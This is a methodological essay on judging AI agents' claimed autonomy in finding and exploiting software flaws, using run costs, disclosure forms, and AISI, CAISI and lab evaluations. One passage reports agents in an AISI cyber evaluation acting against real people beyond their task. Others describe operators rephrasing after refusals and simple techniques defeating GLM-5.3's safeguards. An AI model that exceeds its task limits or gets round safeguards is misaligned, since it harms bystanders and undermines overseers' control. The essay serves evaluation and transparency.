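The thousand OpenBSD runs cost under $20,000. The run that found the main flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn that this figure "only makes sense with full hindsight". At an average of $20 per run, $50 pays for two runs. If each run has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding the flaw, two runs would find it about 0.2% of the time.

If runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n runs is

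1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.001 and n = 1,000, the chance of finding the flaw is about 63%, so someone who repeated the entire search would miss it more than a third of the time. Raising the chance to 95% would take about 3,000 runs and cost about $60,000.

The one-in-a-thousand rate is only an estimate. With one success in 1,000 runs, the 95% confidence interval for p extends from roughly 0.003% to 0.56%. At $20 a run, the expected cost of a success could be anywhere from about $3,600 to more than $600,000. The $20,000 Anthropic spent is therefore a poor forecast of what the next search would cost.

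The runs also weren't identical, because the harness directed agents to different files. Suppose ten of the thousand agents started on the faulty file and each had a 10% chance of finding the flaw, and the rest had no chance. The chance of at least one success would be 65%, nearly the same as before, but extra runs would help only if the harness directed them to that file. Evaluators should therefore report how many runs covered each part of the target and how many of those runs found the same flaw.

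The $20,000 search also produced several dozen other findings, so it would be unfair to attribute the whole cost to one flaw. If there were 40 findings in all, the average would be $500 each, before the cost of human review.

Comparing models on unequal numbers of runs can also be misleading. A model with a 0.1% success rate has a 63% chance of finding a flaw in 1,000 runs, while one with a 0.5% rate has only a 39% chance in 100 runs, so the better model would probably look worse. Repetition doesn't improve precision either. If 2% of runs produce a false report, a thousand runs will produce about 20 false reports.

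### Duplicates and unpublished failures

Repeated searches find the same flaws more than once. Anthropic's totals fell in three categories from October to November, and *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that many reported findings had turned out to be duplicates of other Anthropic findings. An evaluator should merge duplicates before counting.

Other duplicates arise when someone else finds the same flaw. Garrity identified 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, and his company, VulnCheck, describes an OpenSSL flaw that AISLE had found and fixed well before Anthropic's report. Finding such a flaw can still be evidence of unaided discovery if the fix wasn't public when the agent ran. The evaluator should compare the patch date with the date of the run rather than the date of the report, because a finding can wait months for review before anyone reports it.

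Garrity also questioned Anthropic's true-positive rate because its ledger listed more withdrawn or duplicate findings (247) than fixed ones (202). That comparison is weak evidence of false reports, because Anthropic also marks an entry as withdrawn when an edit gives it a new identifying code, and a real flaw can go unfixed for a long time. His complaint about the record-keeping is stronger, since the dashboard listed 421 patched findings at the time, compared with the ledger's 202.

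Companies also choose which discoveries to describe. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier objects that Anthropic withholds details and asks readers to trust it. The company has a good reason to keep unpatched flaws secret, but outsiders can't check most of its claims. As a partial remedy, Anthropic publishes a hash of each finding on its ledger. The hash is a short code calculated from the full description, so when the description comes out, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that the text hasn't changed. A match shows that Anthropic had written the description by the time it published the hash, but not whether the flaw is real, how much steering the agent received or how many other runs failed.

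Unpublished failures can distort the record even if every published success is genuine. If 20 teams each have a 5% chance of a spectacular result, the chance that at least one gets it is 64%. Readers who hear only from a successful team will overestimate the next team's chances. An evaluator can guard against this by writing down the targets, the number of runs and the stopping rule before testing, and publishing a hash of that plan. The evaluator can then publish the full plan with the results, including every target on which the agent found nothing.

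## Reporting the degree of autonomy

A test plan published in advance helps only if the results include enough detail to compare with it. Most accounts of AI-discovered flaws spread that detail through a narrative, where a reader can easily miss an omission. A standard form makes omissions easier to see because unanswered questions stay blank.

### A form with ten fields

An evaluator should complete one form for each published result. A field should read "unknown" if nobody recorded the answer, and "withheld" if the evaluator has the answer but is keeping it private.

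| Field | What to report | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Model and safeguards | Exact version, and which of the developer's cyber safeguards were on | Assuming that the public version would do the same |
| Harness | Version number and all built-in guidance | Crediting the model with its developers' knowledge |
| Starting information | The first prompt, word for word, and anything else the agent could read about the flaw | Mistaking work on a known flaw for discovery |
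| Target | Who chose it and why, and the exact software version | Crediting the agent with a person's choice |
| Human input | Interventions by type, and human minutes | Calling a guided run autonomous |
| Runs, budget and cost | Number of runs, the limit on each and the total cost | Taking the price of one lucky run for the price of a search |
| Stopping rule | What ended each run, and whether someone set the rule beforehand | Mistaking an exhausted budget for a lack of ability |
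| Checking | The oracle, the human reviewers, their hours and what they rejected | Crediting the agent with its reviewers' work |
| Denominator and selection | Every target and finding, including failures, and how the evaluator chose the published cases | Taking the best case for a typical one |
| Autonomy level | A separate grade for each task | Extending a grade for finding flaws to repairing them |

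The first field needs to specify the model's version and safeguards as well as its name, because a score from one version may be a poor guide to how another performs. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-deployment version of GPT-6.2 Astra without its cyber safeguards. OpenAI then launched the model with tighter safeguards, and it reserves for approved security users a version that refuses less.

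Safeguards can reverse a comparison of two models' hacking ability. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, which are designed to trick a model into giving forbidden help, while GPT-5.6 Sol refuses 59%. Someone who tested both models with safeguards on might conclude that Astra, the newer model, was worse at hacking.

The number of runs matters most when a score counts a challenge as solved if any run succeeds. Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 challenges in one suite "at least once", and extra attempts alone can raise that score.

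Reporting separate autonomy levels for discovery and exploitation prevents a misreading that headlines can easily cause. Calif said its FreeBSD exploit was, to its knowledge, the first of its kind "both discovered and exploited by an AI". Anthropic's search had found the flaw, and a different model then exploited it while Calif's operator sent 44 prompts. Calif's description may be accurate, but a reader could think it refers to a single unaided effort.

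### The form for two published results

The table below shows the form filled in for OpenAI's Linux run and Calif's session. "Blank" means the answer is missing from Calif's post. "Not found" means the answer is missing from OpenAI's summary and the news reports but may be in OpenAI's full post, which has sections on method and cost.

| Field | OpenAI's Linux run | Calif's FreeBSD session |
|---|---|---|
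| Model and safeguards | "Our cyber model"; news reports disagree on which one. Safeguards: not found | "Claude"; Carlini and colleagues identify it as Opus 4.6. Safeguards: blank |
| Harness | Five kinds of agent in a fixed sequence. Version and prompts: not found | Blank |
| Starting information | The kernel, which scout agents narrowed to 2.8 million lines. Any known flaws in the prompts: not found | A public advisory describing the flaw |
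| Target | OpenAI chose the kernel. Kernel version: not found | Calif chose the flaw. FreeBSD 14; exact release: blank |
| Human input | Interventions and minutes: not found | 43 interventions after the first prompt, all published. Minutes: blank |
| Runs, budget and cost | One run, about 30 hours, $1.2 million. Spending limit: not found | One session, about 4 hours of model work. Other sessions, budget and cost: blank |
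| Stopping rule | Not found | Blank |
| Checking | Reproduction in a virtual machine, then root access; a person checked every exploit and patch. Hours and rejections: not found | Root access on a test machine. Independent check: blank |
| Denominator and selection | 2,308 candidates, 1,724 reproduced, 948 exploited. Earlier runs: not found | One flaw. Other flaws attempted: blank |
| Autonomy level | Discover and validate: A4 if nobody intervened. Patch: no grade without the share of correct patches. Validate patches: no grade, since people checked them | Validate: A3. Other tasks: not attempted |

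Calif's public record is strongest on human input and weakest on cost and failed attempts, while OpenAI's is nearly the opposite. Readers therefore can't calculate or compare how much human work each result took.

The identity of OpenAI's model is uncertain. OpenNET names GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Cyber, while Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, calls the model unreleased. These descriptions are hard to reconcile because Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that vetted defenders were getting GPT-5.6-Cyber, a more permissive version of GPT-5.6 Sol. The unidentified model found about five times as many privilege escalation flaws in the kernel as Sol did. If OpenNET is right, some of that gap could come from fewer refusals instead of greater skill.

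Reports should also list human minutes beside the cost. OpenNET divides the total cost by the number of exploits to get $1,279 each, then compares that with the $20,000 to $70,000 that hacking contests pay for a similar exploit. But a contest prize has to cover a person's labour, while OpenAI's figure covers only API usage. If people spent two hours checking each exploit at $150 an hour, the cost would rise to about $1,580 per exploit. The run would still look cheap, unless designing the pipeline took a lot of staff time.

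Calif's list of prompts is unusually complete, but it may be the model's copy and not an independent log, because the operator ended by asking the model to repeat everything the operator had typed during the session. Prompts 18 and 30 are identical down to a typing error. The operator may have sent the same message twice, or the model may have listed it twice. A log written by the harness would show which happened.

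The session count is unclear too. Calif mentions two exploits that used different strategies, and says someone privately shared another exploit with the company. The 44 prompts cover one session, so a reader can't tell how much help the other exploit took. A commenter on the post reports that Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 both refused to build an exploit for this flaw. Different wording or different access could explain the refusals, which is why the blank safeguards field matters.

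### What government evaluators disclose

AISI provides a good example of stated conditions in its December account of Zero Energy, a simulated company network. Its builders had deliberately planted no way in. The agents received one objective, to gain administrative control of the company's research systems, "and nothing else", as Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. Several conditions limit what the result means:

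- Safeguards were off. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the results don't reflect performance in public use, where safeguards are on.
- Automated protection ran on the machines, but no person or AI responded to alerts. The test therefore can't show whether the models would have escaped notice.
- One set of Windows protections was off because it worked badly inside nested virtual machines, and the software updates dated from before September 2026.
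- The agents had no internet access.
- The agents had no login credentials, but an error in the router's set-up let them reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that finished, and Thesis9 explains that an unrelated fault cut the twelfth short. Reporting the lost run is good practice, because leaving out incomplete runs without saying so can hide failures. Twelve successes in 12 runs give 95% confidence that the true success rate is at least 78%, but only under the conditions of this test.

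AISI reports typical runs as well as the best one. Zorz gives GPT-6.2 Astra's median as 15.4 hours, 73.1 million tokens and $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some news coverage compared those five hours with the five months AISI spent building the network, but Thesis9 points out that this compares passing a test with building one.

No calculation can correct the result for the router error, because without the error the models might have broken into the outer machines anyway or failed there every time. AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately in the next version. Until then, the result is good evidence of how well the models move through a hardened network, but weaker evidence of how well they get into one.

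Other conditions could make the models look weaker than they are. AISI notes that a better harness, a larger budget or a human steering the agent might improve the results, and that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompting. AISI didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker. To judge how hard the test was, readers need to know about both the router error, which alone would make it seem too easy, and the budget, which alone would make it seem too hard.

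A fixed list of limitations also makes progress between tests easier to see. AISI reported that its earlier networks lacked active defenders, defensive tools and penalties for setting off alerts. Zero Energy added defensive tools but still had no active defenders.

### What laboratories disclose

Laboratories tend to describe safeguards more precisely than human input. OpenAI published its safety test report, or system card, for GPT-6.2 on 17 November. Thesis9 reports that the card rates both GPT-6.2 models as Critical for cybersecurity and explains who may use the more permissive version. But OpenAI hasn't disclosed how often experts intervened during the assessment of the original Astra, and Anthropic hasn't disclosed how often they intervened for its browser exploits.

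A reader could fill in more of the form from Anthropic's April account of Mythos Preview. Carlini and colleagues report the harness, the number of runs on OpenBSD, their total cost and the checks that followed. They quote the prompt for the final checking agent but only summarise the one that starts the search, saying it "essentially amounts to" a request for a vulnerability. Publishing the search prompt would take one paragraph and show whether it contained any hints.

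### Barbero's proposal for bug reports

A software maintainer who receives an AI-assisted report needs some of the same information. Mikaël Barbero sets out a list in the Eclipse Foundation's *The Vulnerability Report Is Dead. Long Live the Prompt!*; the foundation hosts open-source software projects. He proposes that such a report include:

- the prompt that started the analysis
- the model's name and version
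- the amount of context the model received
- the files and exact version of the software it examined
- the tools it could use
- whether anyone verified the finding independently of the model's reasoning
- the effort spent, including runs and retries
- the report that the model generated

Barbero considers the generated report useful but secondary, because it can omit uncertainty and play down failed attempts. The prompt shows whether somebody asked for exploitable flaws or for anything that sounded alarming. He therefore calls the prompt "the new reproduction step".

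That phrase is an overstatement. Anthropic needed a thousand runs to find its main OpenBSD flaw, so a maintainer who reused the prompt once would almost certainly not reproduce the result. For a memory error, the input that causes the crash is far more useful than the prompt. In the address-card example, the maintainer can run the program on the overlong card without knowing about the model. The prompt helps more with logic flaws, where there is often no oracle and the maintainer has to judge the reasoning. Barbero still wants reproduction steps, and his argument for including the prompt as background is sound.

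His list covers the model, the starting information and the checking fairly well, but only part of the harness and effort fields. It doesn't cover safeguards, the stopping rule, who chose the target or what people did after the first prompt. For Calif's session, it would require reporting only the prompt that asked for a test environment and a way to trigger the flaw. It would leave out the operator's later corrections, including four rejected approaches. Someone measuring autonomy needs to know about those corrections, though a maintainer deciding whether a flaw is real may not.

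Barbero's eight-item list could still serve as a short version of the form. A volunteer who reports one bug can reasonably complete it and add a sentence about any later help, but a laboratory that announces hundreds of flaws should complete all ten fields.

### Transcripts can expose unpatched flaws

A full transcript may show an attacker where a flaw is and how to exploit it. Removing the exploit code isn't always enough. McIntosh found that even the name of the affected service could reveal too much.

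An evaluator can publish most of the form immediately, because the number of interventions, human minutes, runs and total cost reveal almost nothing about a particular flaw. The prompt, the target's name and the transcript are sensitive, so the evaluator can mark them as withheld and give a release date. Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic, for example, promise to publish the documents behind their undisclosed findings within 135 days of reporting each flaw, once disclosure is complete.

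Delaying release reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because many systems stay unpatched after a fix comes out. To let readers judge the amount of steering sooner, the evaluator could release the human messages first, with technical hints removed, and the agent's exploit work later.

Publishing hashes in advance makes delayed disclosure easier to trust, but the hashes in Anthropic's April post cover only vulnerabilities and exploits, not the help the model received. To support a claim about autonomy, an evaluator should hash the complete log, including every human message, as soon as the run ends.

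The text needs a long random string added before hashing. Without one, an outsider can guess a short, predictable text, such as "no interventions, one run", by hashing likely versions until one matches. The evaluator must also number the runs and commit to opening every hash by a fixed date, so that any missing run is obvious. Otherwise, the evaluator could publish a hundred hashes and open only those for the runs that look good. These precautions don't prove that the log was complete, because a person can give advice by phone without recording it.

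### Harnesses can be trade secrets

Companies that sell a harness have a good reason to keep its prompts private. If a competitor can copy years of expert guidance from an appendix, fewer companies will pay to develop it. Barbero has little sympathy with this argument and writes that reporters shouldn't treat prompts as a "proprietary magic trick".

His position is reasonable for a maintainer, who is being asked to do free work based on the report. It is less convincing for a whole harness, because a company can describe the kinds of guidance built into it without publishing the text. For example, the company could state that the harness contains general advice on testing small components first, names no file in the target and didn't change after the company chose the target. If true, this description gives a reader most of the information the form requires.

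A third party can check a company's reported degree of autonomy. The reviewer would read the harness and a random sample of logs under a confidentiality agreement, complete the reporting form independently and publish only that form. AISI's pre-launch test of GPT-6.2 Astra shows that a laboratory can give outsiders sensitive access. However, that test measured what the model could do, and auditing a company's claimed result would also require access to its logs.

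A reviewer can confirm only what the logs they are given show, so one who sees the successful run but not the 50 failures before it can confirm the number of interventions but not the number of attempts. The published statement should therefore name who paid for the review, who selected the logs and which fields the reviewer couldn't confirm. Readers still have to trust the reviewer, but that is better than having to trust the company that benefits from the claim.

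### Logging takes time and money

A full log is easy to store but takes a long time to read. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy contained 73.1 million tokens, which would fill about 300 megabytes at roughly four characters per token. That is perhaps 55 million words, or more than 3,600 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. The true reading time is probably much lower, because a harness repeatedly sends the model much of the same text, but no evaluator will read every line of every run.

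Most of the form doesn't require that. The harness can automatically record the model version, budget, cost and reason for stopping, and extract every human message into a separate file. For a session like Calif's, two people who each spent two minutes coding each prompt would need about three hours in total. That is a burden for a small team, but trivial compared with a $1.2 million run. For long agent logs, an evaluator can use a model to flag suspicious passages for people to review, as CAISI did when it looked for cheating.

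Safety requirements are also making detailed records a normal part of this work. In August 2026, AISI reported that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken action against real people, beyond the limits of their task. It paused its riskiest tests and, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), now monitors evaluations in real time and restricts internet access more tightly. Evaluators who watch agents this closely already have to record their actions, so keeping those records takes little extra work.

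Human work is harder to record because a harness doesn't capture what people do away from it, such as a conversation between two researchers over lunch. A timesheet with five-minute entries would catch most of this work if staff filled it in as they went. If they reconstruct their time a week later, the form should label the figure as an estimate.

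## Comparing models across published results

Two carefully documented results can still be hard to compare. One team may have spent $20,000 searching an operating system for vulnerabilities, and another $200 searching a web application with a different harness. A reader can't rerun either search, but can usually work out which differences matter and which conclusions hold despite them.

### An order of checks

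A comparison of published results starts with the task, because results on different tasks can't be compared. The target comes last because it nearly always differs, and a reader who started there would reject almost every comparison.

| Check | What still follows if it fails |
|---|---|
| Same task | The success rates aren't comparable. An agent that found a flaw and exploited it has still shown both abilities. |
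| Same starting information | If the agent with less information did at least as well, its result stands. |
| Same autonomy level | The unsteered result is evidence about the model, and the guided one about the model and the person together. |
| Similar budget | A success on the smaller budget stands. A failure on it is weak evidence of inability. |
| Same standard of proof | Recount both results by the stricter standard, if the published figures allow it. |
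| Same kind of target | Each result shows what is possible on its own target, but they don't rank the models. |

The second check, what information each model started with, is easy to overlook when two headline results match. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, built working exploits for six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each. This resembles Anthropic's browser attacks from October, but GLM-5.3 started from security fixes that were public before users received them, so its result is not evidence that it could have found the flaws itself.

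A published success is a lower bound on a model's ability, because the model might have done more with a better harness or a larger budget. For the same reason, a model that failed at a task may still be able to do it.

When several checks fail, it helps to note which agent each difference favoured. Suppose agent A proves the flaw in 70 of 100 address-card programs with a $50 budget and no hints. Agent B proves it in 50 with a $200 budget and a hint naming the faulty component. Both differences favoured B, so A still ranks higher. If A had received the hint and B the larger budget, each would have had one advantage, and the results would not support a ranking.

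### What the timeline of autonomy levels supports

Lbath and colleagues date each grade from the first source that documents it. For discovery, the main steps are:

- Early 2024 (A2, capable): models carried out single steps in pipelines that people had designed, such as writing fuzzing harnesses.
- October 2024 (A3, capable): agents planned the whole search and found zero-days.
- May 2025 (A3, expert): maintainers confirmed or fixed 94% of the bugs that an agent called RepoAudit reported.
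- June 2025 (A4, capable): XBOW's agent worked unattended, and companies judged 72% of its closed reports genuine.
- August 2025 (A4, expert): a system for Android apps reached 97%.
- May 2026 (A4, expert on audited code): Mythos Preview reached expert precision on code that specialists had examined for years.

These steps share a task, and the scale records the autonomy level, but the comparison fails most of the other checks. The results on the map don't share a common budget, and the targets changed from websites to phone apps to long-audited open-source code. The standard of proof also changed: companies on HackerOne judged XBOW's reports, while outside firms judged most of Mythos Preview's. Lbath and colleagues write that the Android system "confirmed 97% of its reported zero-days", but this doesn't establish whether anyone else confirmed them.

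The timeline is therefore evidence that someone had achieved each result by the date given, but it can't be used to estimate a rate of improvement. The precision figures of 72% and 97%, dated two months apart, describe different systems searching different software, so the difference between them isn't an improvement in precision. Each date is the latest that the ability could have first appeared, and an agent may have had it long before anyone published a result.

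### How far public and open-weight systems trail

Lbath and colleagues also measure the delay between the first unattended system of any kind and the first one that anyone can sign up for (public) or download (open-weight). The table gives their figures for discovery, in months. The ranges show how the delay changes when the earliest source at either end is left out.

| | Capable precision | Expert precision |
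|---|---|---|
| Public systems | 5.0 (2.8 to 9.9) | 8.9 (0.2 to 9.7) |
| Open-weight models | 9.9 (7.8 to 15.9) | 13.7 (at least 5.0) |

The ranges are wide because so few systems determine the dates. The table uses six dates, and four of them (June 2025, August 2025, April 2026 and October 2026) rest on one source each. Without the Android system, the earliest date for expert precision would be May 2026. Public systems reached the same grade that month, so their delay would shrink from almost nine months to about a week. The range for the 13.7-month delay has no upper limit because only one open-weight result directly documents expert precision.

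Estimates based on test scores are shorter. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap between open-weight models and the best closed models at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* reported that the gap had broadly held. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published in October, used a cybersecurity index from the research group Epoch AI and put GLM-5.3 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models.

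These figures measure different events. A test score is available within days of a model's release, but a model enters the map of real-world results only after someone builds or adapts a harness, searches real software, has the findings judged and publishes the precision. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the open-weight model behind the October 2026 date, came out around April, so about six of its 13.7 months passed after anyone could download it. One can't simply subtract those six months, because the Android system's model had probably also been available for a while.

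Estimates of the same model's lag can differ because they count back from different dates. Lbath and colleagues cite a CAISI assessment that put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the US frontier. GLM-5.3 came out in August, which points to April, the month of Mythos Preview. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe Epoch's result as a match with the top closed models "from 6-7 months ago". Counting back from their publication date, 23 October, gives March or April, which is consistent with the CAISI assessment, but counting back from August gives January or February. Anyone who quotes a lag should give both the model's release date and the estimate's publication date.

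The shorter figures are safer for planning defences, because an attacker can use a model as soon as it is released. The longer figures are better evidence of when unattended discovery with open-weight models was established.

### Refusals that look like a need for help

Developers of closed models usually train them to refuse some requests and add separate filters that block requests or answers. When a refusal or a filter stops an agent, a person may rephrase the request or take over a step. The log then contains an intervention that has little to do with the model's skill.

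McIntosh encountered this when he repeated his Windows search with open-weight models on his own computers. The open-weight models needed "a bit more help, but a lot less convincing" than the closed model. A single count of interventions would combine both, and could make the open-weight and closed models look equally dependent on him. Evaluators should label prompts that only respond to a refusal.

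Government evaluators mostly deal with safeguards before the run. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI tested US models with their separate filters off but their trained-in refusals on. It ran open-weight models on its own servers without adding filters. It then tested safeguards separately, with the US models configured as they are for the public. GLM-5.2 refused most of the openly malicious requests, but it never refused during ten exploit-writing tasks. A model's refusal rate in one kind of test is therefore a poor guide to how often it will refuse in another.

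AISI handled the trained-in refusals more simply, by rerunning a task whenever DeepSeek V4 Pro refused it, which happened occasionally. Because nobody rewrote the prompt, a script could do the same, and the run stays unsteered. The retries still affect the score. If a model refuses 20% of attempts and solves half of the rest, its success rate is 50% if refused attempts are replaced and 40% if they count as failures. Both rates are useful, as long as the evaluator states how refusals were counted.

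Tests run with filters off measure what a model can do, which may be more than an outside user can get from it. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but failed against Claude models with safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. Still, it is plausible that GLM-5.3's safeguards are easier to bypass, since anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can remove its refusals.

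### Harnesses that suit one model

CAISI gives every model the same plain ReAct loop and a fixed budget. That avoids handing one developer's model its home harness.

Small details of the test set-up can change a score. Z.ai recommends a prompt that tells GLM-5.2 how to format its answers to mathematics problems, and without it CAISI's scores were 5 to 10% lower. CAISI also reproduced two of Z.ai's published benchmark results before relying on its own set-up, a check that takes little effort and can reveal that another developer's model is badly configured. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21% on ExploitBench. Two weeks later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported 24% for the same model on the same benchmark, without explaining the change. A three-point gap between scores from two publications may therefore not reflect any difference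 between the models.

AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly. It also gave the models equal token limits, although their costs differed widely. At advertised prices, an attempt of 100 million tokens on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so an attacker could make about 71 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. Equal token limits are appropriate for comparing ability per attempt, but comparing what an attacker can afford to do requires giving each model the same budget.

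To combine results from different benchmarks, CAISI uses item response theory, a method from school testing. It estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, so that

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

On CAISI's published scale, a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. A model with a 20% chance at a task has odds of 1 to 4, so a model 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 4, or a 71% chance. The scale makes it possible to compare two models that took somewhat different tests, but it reduces "cyber ability" to a single number. Mythos Preview scored 57% on ExploitBench against 41% for GPT-5.5, while GPT-5.5 scored 71% on a set of hacking puzzles against 66% for Mythos Preview. The second gap could be chance, but if it isn't, no single number can represent both results.

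The number's reliability also depends on the tests used to produce it. UK AISI and CAISI warn that their estimate for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a wider margin of error because it is based on ExploitBench alone.

### Targets that earlier models have searched

Real software changes between searches, partly because maintainers fix the flaws that earlier searches found. Suppose a program contains 80 easy flaws and 20 hard ones. An older model finds 60 of the easy flaws and 4 of the hard ones, and the maintainers fix all 64. A newer model that catches 90% of easy flaws and half of hard ones then finds 26 of the 36 that remain. It would have found 82 on the original program. Anyone who compared the published totals, 64 and 26, would wrongly rank the older model higher.

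It is uncertain how much this matters in practice. Agents seem to converge on the same flaws. Other people had also found both of the flaws McIntosh found, and Lbath and colleagues describe three parties reporting one flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks. An estimate from before these systems existed was that others rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held zero-days in a year.

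However, public records show no sign that the supply of flaws is running out. From July to October 2026, people reported severe flaws at least ten years old 6 to 11 times as often as in 2025. This comparison covers only software where the age of a flaw is known, which is most of the Linux kernel but only 2 to 3% of everything else. A small, heavily searched project such as curl could have few flaws left that current models can find, while the kernel still has many.

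ExploitBench and AISI use targets that aren't repaired between tests. ExploitBench gives the model an old build of V8 that still contains the flaw, and AISI builds its own simulated networks. But ExploitBench also gives the model the patch, so it measures only exploitation, not discovery. These tests can rank models fairly, but they don't show which model would find more zero-days in real software. To measure that, an evaluator could give every model the same snapshot of a project from before the first AI search and withhold all later fixes. Models trained after the fixes were published might remember them, so evaluators should report training dates with the scores.

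### Two precision figures that look alike

Independent reviewers confirmed 90.6% of Mythos Preview's assessed findings. In October 2026, 94.5% of the reports from DeepSeek V4 Pro, running in a published harness, proved true. Lbath and colleagues grade both results as unattended discovery with at least expert precision. These percentages do not establish that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a free model, has overtaken Mythos Preview, a restricted one.

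| Check | Mythos Preview, 90.6% | DeepSeek V4 Pro, 94.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Discovery | Discovery |
| Starting information | No pointer to a flaw | No pointer to a flaw; other context unclear |
| Autonomy level | A4 | A4 |
| Budget | Not given with the figure | Not given with the figure |
| Standard of proof | Mostly outside firms (E3) | Checkable details (E2) |
| Target | Many projects, including long-audited code | One production codebase |

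The results cover the same task at the same level of autonomy, but the targets differ. That difference probably favoured DeepSeek, because the other model was tested on long-audited code, where the easy flaws are mostly gone. DeepSeek's findings were also held to a weaker standard of proof. The results therefore don't establish that DeepSeek is ahead.

The lead is also small. Lbath and colleagues let a single source set a grade if it covers hundreds of results, so the 94.5% could have come from 200 reports. If 189 of those were correct, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 90% to 97%, which includes Mythos Preview's figure.

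The comparison supports the conclusion that by October 2026, a publicly downloadable model in a publicly available harness could search a real codebase unattended and deliver reports about as reliable as an expert's. Neither companies nor attackers need access to a restricted model to get trustworthy reports on similar code.

Comparing precision does not show that DeepSeek V4 Pro finds as many flaws as Mythos Preview, or flaws as difficult, because precision leaves out the flaws that an agent misses. When CAISI ran both models in the same harness on its hacking puzzles, Mythos Preview solved 66% and DeepSeek V4 Pro an estimated 32%. Solving puzzles is different from finding zero-days, but the gap is a good reason to doubt that the two models are equally capable.
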